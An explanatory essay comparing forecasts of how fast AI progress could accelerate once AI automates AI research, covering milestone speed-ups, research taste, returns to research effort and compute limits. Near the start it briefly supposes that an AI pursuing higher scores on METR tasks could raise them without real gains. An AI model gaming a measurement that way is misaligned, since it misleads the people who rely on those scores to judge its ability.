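The argument is strongest for research that is quick to test. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The argument is weaker where easy measurements miss something important. METR tests AI on well-specified tasks and warns that the link between its results and broader real-world ability is uncertain, so an AI that pursued higher scores could raise them without improving as much at research. Methods that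 work in small experiments can also fail in large models, and finding out takes expensive training runs.

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He then expects a single year to bring as much progress as OpenAI made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Soon afterwards, AI would match the best experts in every field, by 2030 and plausibly as early as 2027. For all this to happen, AI would only have to start out as good at AI research as the best people.

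The next year should help show whether Patel or Naam is right. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If Patel is right, progress should then become much more than twice as fast as it was before October 2025. Naam's view will look much stronger if AI takes over most of the research and the pace stays near its current level.

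## Models that turn a gap in research skill into a rate of progress

Patel and Naam disagree about how much faster AI research will go as AI gets better at it. Nobody can measure this above the human level yet, because no AI is better at AI research as a whole than the people who lead it. Forecasters therefore estimate how much more the best researcher at an AI company contributes than a typical one, then assume that improving on the best researcher would bring similar gains.

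### The milestones in AI 2027

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the numbers behind it in *Takeoff Forecast*. They define four milestones and estimate how many times as fast AI software would improve at each one as it would if people did the research without AI.

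| Milestone | Ability | Speed of progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | does the best programmer's job | 5 times | probably about 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | does the best AI researcher's job | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | vastly better than the best AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | |

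Despite its name, the superhuman AI researcher only has to match the skill of the company's best human researcher. But it works 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers. In this forecast, the speed and number of copies make progress 25 times as fast, and a large advantage in skill speeds it up by another factor of ten.

People alone would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best researchers to one that is vastly better. If AI makes progress 25 times as fast at the start and 250 times as fast at the end, this takes between three and four months. If AI's growing lead in research skill added no speed and the speed-up stayed at 25, it would still take only nine months. That lead matters much more for the last step, from vastly better AI to superintelligence, which would take people alone 95 years. At 25 times the speed, this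 step would take almost four years. If the speed-up rises from 250 to 2,000 along the way, it takes only about two months.

The 19 years is little more than a guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and 380 years of work at 25 times the speed would take 15 years. The speed-ups are also rough, and the figure of 25 comes mostly from surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make programming about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

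In December 2025 the group replaced these forecasts with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The forecasters had found that their earlier prediction of when AI would automate programming wrongly assumed that doubling the speed of research would permanently double the rate of progress, even though improvements get harder to find. The prediction also left out the computing power that experiments need. Fixing these and other problems moved their forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later.

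In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing about 70–90% as fast as in the original *AI 2027* scenario. That is a good record for such a specific forecast, but it covers only the period before the milestones in the table, so it doesn't test the 25-fold and 250-fold speed-ups.

### Research taste

The newer model treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Better coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, while better taste makes each experiment more useful:

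research effort = research taste × rate of experiments

A team with twice the taste learns as much from 50 experiments as another team learns from 100.

The forecasters assume that taste is lognormally distributed among researchers, like output in Shockley's model. In the December 2025 version, the best of about 1,000 researchers gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher. The best of 1,000 is roughly three SDs above the median, so each SD multiplies taste by about 1.55. Sinatra and colleagues found a similar factor, 1.6 per SD, for citations per paper in physics.

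The forecasters' evidence for the rule is a survey with only 12 responses, which they advise treating with great caution. It suggests that a standard deviation is worth about the same factor between good and top researchers as between median and top ones, which supports using a constant factor within the human range. But the survey can't show whether the factor stays the same above the best person, and the respondents may have mistaken credit or luck for taste.

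Researchers' pay is not a good substitute for such opinions. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* points out that top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies haven't run, and that many manage teams. So a company may pay someone ten times the usual salary even if their taste is only slightly better.

In this model, copying an AI can greatly improve a company's research taste even if the AI is no better than the best human researcher. AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's overall taste is the average after those replacements. With the numbers above, an all-human team averages about 1.1 times the median. If AI matches the best researcher and replaces everyone else, the average rises to 3.7 times the median, a 3.4-fold increase. To increase it by the same factor again, AI would need to be almost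 three SDs better than the best researcher.

However, a plain average probably understates a human team's research taste. The best researchers at a company often choose the direction for everyone else, so the company may already get much of the benefit of their taste. If so, copying them would add less than the model implies, and more of any large gain would have to come from AI with better taste than theirs.

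### What twice the gap is worth

The newer model defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median. If the best human researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI is six above the best and nine above the median.

Three SDs multiply taste by 3.7, so nine SDs multiply it by 3.7³, or about 51. Compared with the best researcher, the AI gets 3.7², or about 14, times as much from each experiment. These results depend heavily on the starting number:

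| Best researcher compared with the median | Value of one SD | AI compared with the median | AI compared with the best researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.26 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 3.7 times | 1.55 times | 51 times | 14 times |
| 4 times | 1.59 times | 64 times | 16 times |
| 4.35 times | 1.63 times | 82 times | 19 times |
| 10 times | 2.15 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |

The AI Futures Project's three forecasters now use median estimates of 4, 4 and 4.35. Nobody has measured this quantity well, and even a small change in it, from 3.7 to 4.35, raises the result from 51 to 82. If the best researcher is worth ten ordinary ones, then by the same calculation the AI would be worth 1,000 ordinary researchers.

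A small edge helps much less. At 3.7, an AI one SD above the best researcher would get about 1.5 times as much from each experiment. That gain is useful, but a company with enough hardware could match it by running 50% more experiments.

The meaning of nine SDs is also unclear. The forecasters imagine drawing an unlimited number of researchers from parallel Earths and asking how rare the AI's taste would be among them. On a bell curve, nine SDs is about one in nine billion billion. As with an IQ of 250, no real population could be large enough to check this. The definition gives the model a number to use, but nobody knows whether a mind that far beyond the best researcher would find experiments 14 times as good.

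The model caps taste, because there is a best possible choice of experiments. Taste follows the constant-factor rule closely around the human range, then grows more slowly as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. The AI Futures Project finds that this ceiling slows progress somewhat but usually makes little difference to how soon AI becomes superintelligent.

A much lower ceiling would matter more. If the best possible choice of experiments were worth only 20 times the median researcher's, an AI could never get more than 5.4 times as much from an experiment as the best human, however many standard deviations above humans it was. The gap between the best researchers and perfect taste is therefore as important as the gap between those researchers and their colleagues.

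### Testing taste directly

Researchers have begun to test the taste of AI systems. In a test called TASTE, a model reads pairs of research proposals and predicts which one experts rated higher. The human score is 77%. Anthropic notes that a more common measure of agreement between experts gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

Such a test can show when AI reaches the experts' level, but it is poorly suited to measuring how far AI surpasses them, because an AI with better judgement than the experts would lose points every time it correctly disagreed with them.

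Checking predictions against experimental results avoids this problem. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary results from P-Zero Research show that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. This work led Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, to raise his estimate of the best researcher's advantage from 3.7 to 4 and to expect AI's taste to improve faster.

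If these results hold up, AI has already reached the human level at part of taste as defined in the model. But people still supply much of the judgement in AI companies' research. Deciding what a company should work on for the next year is probably harder than predicting the result of an experiment, and no test has measured the harder skill well.

### From computing power to standard deviations

Forecasting how large an edge AI might get also requires knowing how fast its ability grows. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that once AI is about as good as the top humans, each tenfold increase in effective compute could allow three times as many copies, make them run 1.25 times as fast and improve their ability by about 1.2 standard deviations.

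Greenblatt works through a rise of six factors of ten, his median guess for the first year after AI takes over all of AI research:

- about 730 times as many copies (3⁶)
- almost four times the speed (1.25⁶)
- 7.2 SDs more ability (6 × 1.2)

He supposes that AI starts about half an SD below the best AI researchers and one SD below the best people in other fields. It therefore ends up about six SDs above the best humans. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five SDs above the median, so the AI would be about 11 SDs above the median.

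The figure of 1.2 comes from several rough comparisons. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 1.2 SDs on the LSAT, an American law school entrance exam, by 0.5 on the SAT, and by 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. Three later OpenAI models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each improved by about one SD on programming and mathematics competitions, and each step may have involved about ten times as much compute.

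Other comparisons give higher numbers. The link between brain size and IQ in people suggests 2 to 6 SDs per factor of ten, and the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. Greenblatt's AI would finish 5.5 SDs above the best AI researchers at one SD per factor of ten, and more than 23 SDs above them at four. The exams also test skills students learn, not research, and all the language models in these comparisons are now old.

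The AI Futures Model gives a newer estimate. With its median values from December 2025, a tenfold rise in effective compute makes AI's taste about 1.8 times as good, or 1.3 SDs better. The forecasters based this on how quickly AI had crossed the human range on various measures. Their 2026 estimates of the rate are higher, and scaling the earlier result to match them gives roughly 1.4 to 1.9 SDs. This agrees fairly well with Greenblatt's number, but the estimates aren't fully independent, because Lifland commented on Greenblatt's essay before it was published.

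Greenblatt also considers measuring progress by rank. Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. In this version, each tenfold rise in effective compute improves AI's rank by a factor of about 20. Beyond first place, a tenfold improvement means being as good as the best person from ten Earths.

Each factor of ten improves the AI's rank 20-fold, so six improve it by 20⁶, or 64 million times. Starting from about tenth place, the AI would be roughly as good as the best AI researcher from several million Earths. On a bell curve, that is about 2.5 SDs above the best of two million people, which is much less than six SDs above the best human.

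The reason is that each extra SD increases a person's rarity by a larger factor than the last. Going from three SDs to four makes a person about 40 times as rare, but going from ten to eleven makes them about 40,000 times as rare. Each 20-fold gain in rank therefore adds fewer SDs than the one before. If each SD of ability multiplied taste by 1.55, the rank version would make AI's taste about three times as good as the best human's, while the SD version would make it about 14 times as good.

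Greenblatt thinks the rank version may be more accurate near the top of the human range, where AI has historically progressed more slowly than the SD version predicts. Further up, he prefers the SD version. In Go, for example, he thinks the best program anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, although it would have only perhaps a thousand to a hundred million times the effective compute of the first program to surpass humans. If he is right about both ranges, AI would gain a small edge slowly and then a large one faster.

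### The return to research effort

Many models of an intelligence explosion leave out research taste and estimate how fast the amount of AI labour would grow. They use a number called r, the return to research effort, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If that doubling of research makes the software four times as efficient, r is 2.

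An explosion requires r to be above 1. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, so that doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers do this work, so it takes only 1.78 / 2, or 0.89, times as long. In general,

time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

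Tadepalli (2026) collects the published estimates of r in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83 from the history of computer chess, while Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated 1.89 from language models.

| Estimate | r | Each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
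| Davidson and Houlden, low end | 0.4 | 2.8 times as long |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 1.15 times as long |
| Davidson and Houlden, central | 1.2 | 0.89 times as long |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 0.72 times as long |
| Davidson and Houlden, high end | 3.6 | 0.61 times as long |

At the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, the tenth doubling would take more than 11,000 times as long as the first, so progress would practically stop. At the high end, the tenth doubling would take about a ninetieth as long as the first. The data are therefore compatible with both extremely rapid acceleration and no acceleration at all.

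In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed within the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 and nothing else held research back. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

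The calculation starts with AI that can do researchers' jobs and then adds more of it, so it doesn't require AI to be more skilled than human researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says that such models describe an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He thinks they may give a lower limit on the speed of progress, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that helped more. But the models can't show how much a given advantage in skill would add to that speed.

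Ord also questions whether progress could become almost infinitely fast. An improved AI can't help with research until someone has built it, and he calls the time this takes the generation time. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more. For growth to reach infinity at a finite date, even in theory, the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

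A fixed generation time still allows extremely fast progress. If each generation takes three months, and each improves on the last by a factor of 2, then 4, then 8, then 16, AI would be 1,024 times as good after a year. The AI Futures Project added training time to its model in 2026 and found that very fast intelligence explosions became less likely.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Using a single number for AI labour implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Under the usual formula, Tadepalli points out, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and so separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of this work it does with a given amount of computing power.

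With fixed hardware and a fixed number of people, an explosion requires AI to quickly become both cheaper to run and able to do more tasks. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks that only people can do will slow down the rest. The company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more work if AI learns new tasks without getting cheaper.

Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides how fast AI gets cheaper to run by how fast research labour grows:

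0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

These logarithmic growth rates mean that each year AI does about 2.5 times as much with the same computing power, while AI companies' research staff grows about 2.4-fold. At 1.07, each doubling of efficiency would take about 96% as long as the one before, so an explosion would start very slowly.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Better software accounts for a little under half of the growth in the time horizon, and growing computing power accounts for the rest. Tadepalli calculates a return on capability of 3.45,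 well above the required level.

Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases, so AI seems more likely to be held back by the cost of running it than by the range of tasks it can do.

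Efficiency is also where better data would help most. There were no explosions in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth had one.

Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert, so every task in this model is one that people can do, and capability doesn't mean an edge over them. If AI did a task better than any person, the model would count the improvement as efficiency, because it treats one outstanding piece of work as equal to a larger amount of adequate work. Tadepalli's results therefore suggest that an explosion is possible without an edge, but they don't show how much faster an edge would make it.

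### When experiments run short of computing power

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers, but not the computing power they need for experiments. That need may be the most serious obstacle to an explosion that starts with fast copies. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them would have to wait to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on how far extra labour can make up for missing experiments. Tadepalli cites work by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, whose estimates range from almost no substitution to very easy substitution. Jones's θ, which sets how much the weakest part of research holds back the rest, had a median of about −1 across scientific fields. A similar parameter in the AI Futures Model, for coding labour and experiments, has a median of about −0.155. If labour and experiments had equal weight,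 unlimited labour would make research at most twice as fast with a value of −1, but about 87 times as fast with −0.155.

The full model also allows for duplicated work and gives the two inputs different weights. In its 90% range, unlimited coding labour would make AI research between 2 and about 200 times as fast. Running more copies would do very little at the low end of that range, but could transform AI research by itself at the high end.

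Part of the disagreement is about how large experiments have to be. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% of the computing power of the largest training run. A budget that pays for 100 such experiments today would pay for only ten once the largest run was ten times as big. Chan and colleagues say that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest run, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion.

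They also give reasons why experiments could stay small. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do this. Lifland adds that a company with an enormous amount of AI labour could switch to research that needs less computing power. But nobody has shown how often small experiments would be reliable enough.

A shortage of experiments makes better research taste more valuable. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes taste as a multiplier on computing power. Suppose unlimited coding labour makes experiments only ten times as fast. Copies of an AI with the best human's taste would then make research about 34 times as effective as an all-human team's. An AI with taste six standard deviations above the best researcher's would make it more than 460 times as effective, and adding more copies of the human-level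 AI could not close that gap.

This assumes that AI can develop such taste. One critic of the model argues that taste comes from experience of what works and goes out of date as research moves into new areas. An AI would then need many experiments to keep its judgement up to date. If so, limited computing power would slow the growth of the edge as well as the work of the copies, and the figure of 460 would be far too high.

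### When a small edge would grow by itself

In the AI Futures Model, a small edge in research taste can grow into a large one even if computing power stays fixed and coding stops improving. Whether this happens, in what is called a "taste-only singularity", depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

With the median values from December 2025, each doubling of software efficiency makes AI's research taste about 19% better, but research has to become about 24% more effective to keep progress at the same pace. Each doubling of research speed therefore takes 20% longer than the one before. However, the inputs are uncertain enough that doublings got faster in 38% of the forecasters' simulations.

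The value of the best human researcher affects this too, because it sets how much each SD is worth. If everything else in the calculation stays the same, the results are:

| Best researcher compared with the median | Time for each doubling of research speed compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.6 times as long |
| 3.7 times | 1.2 times as long |
| 5.3 times | equally long |
| 10 times | 0.8 times as long |

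If the best researcher is worth more than about 5.3 times as much as the median one, even a tiny edge in research taste would grow at an increasing rate until it neared the ceiling on taste. Below that threshold, a larger edge would make research faster from the start, but improvements in taste alone couldn't stop it from slowing down. As with Fermi's reactor, the return on each improvement matters more than the size of the initial edge.

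The forecasters disagree about how fast AI's taste improves, and this alone could determine whether successive doublings get slower or faster. Lifland's 2026 estimate of the rate is 2.3, while Daniel Kokotajlo's is 3. Scaling the December calculation to their newer values makes each doubling take about 7% longer than the last with Lifland's numbers, but about 10% less time with Kokotajlo's. Neither has strong enough evidence to rule out the other's estimate.

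Growing computing power could also keep a small advantage growing when taste alone could not. In 43% of the December 2025 model's simulations with Lifland's values, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within three years. Taste alone produces an explosion less often. Lifland's own estimate is 60%, partly because AI might also speed up chip design and production.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not model research taste as a separate skill and uses deliberately conservative assumptions. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. A company could reach these levels without AI that has better taste than its best researchers, but computing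 power would have to keep growing for years.
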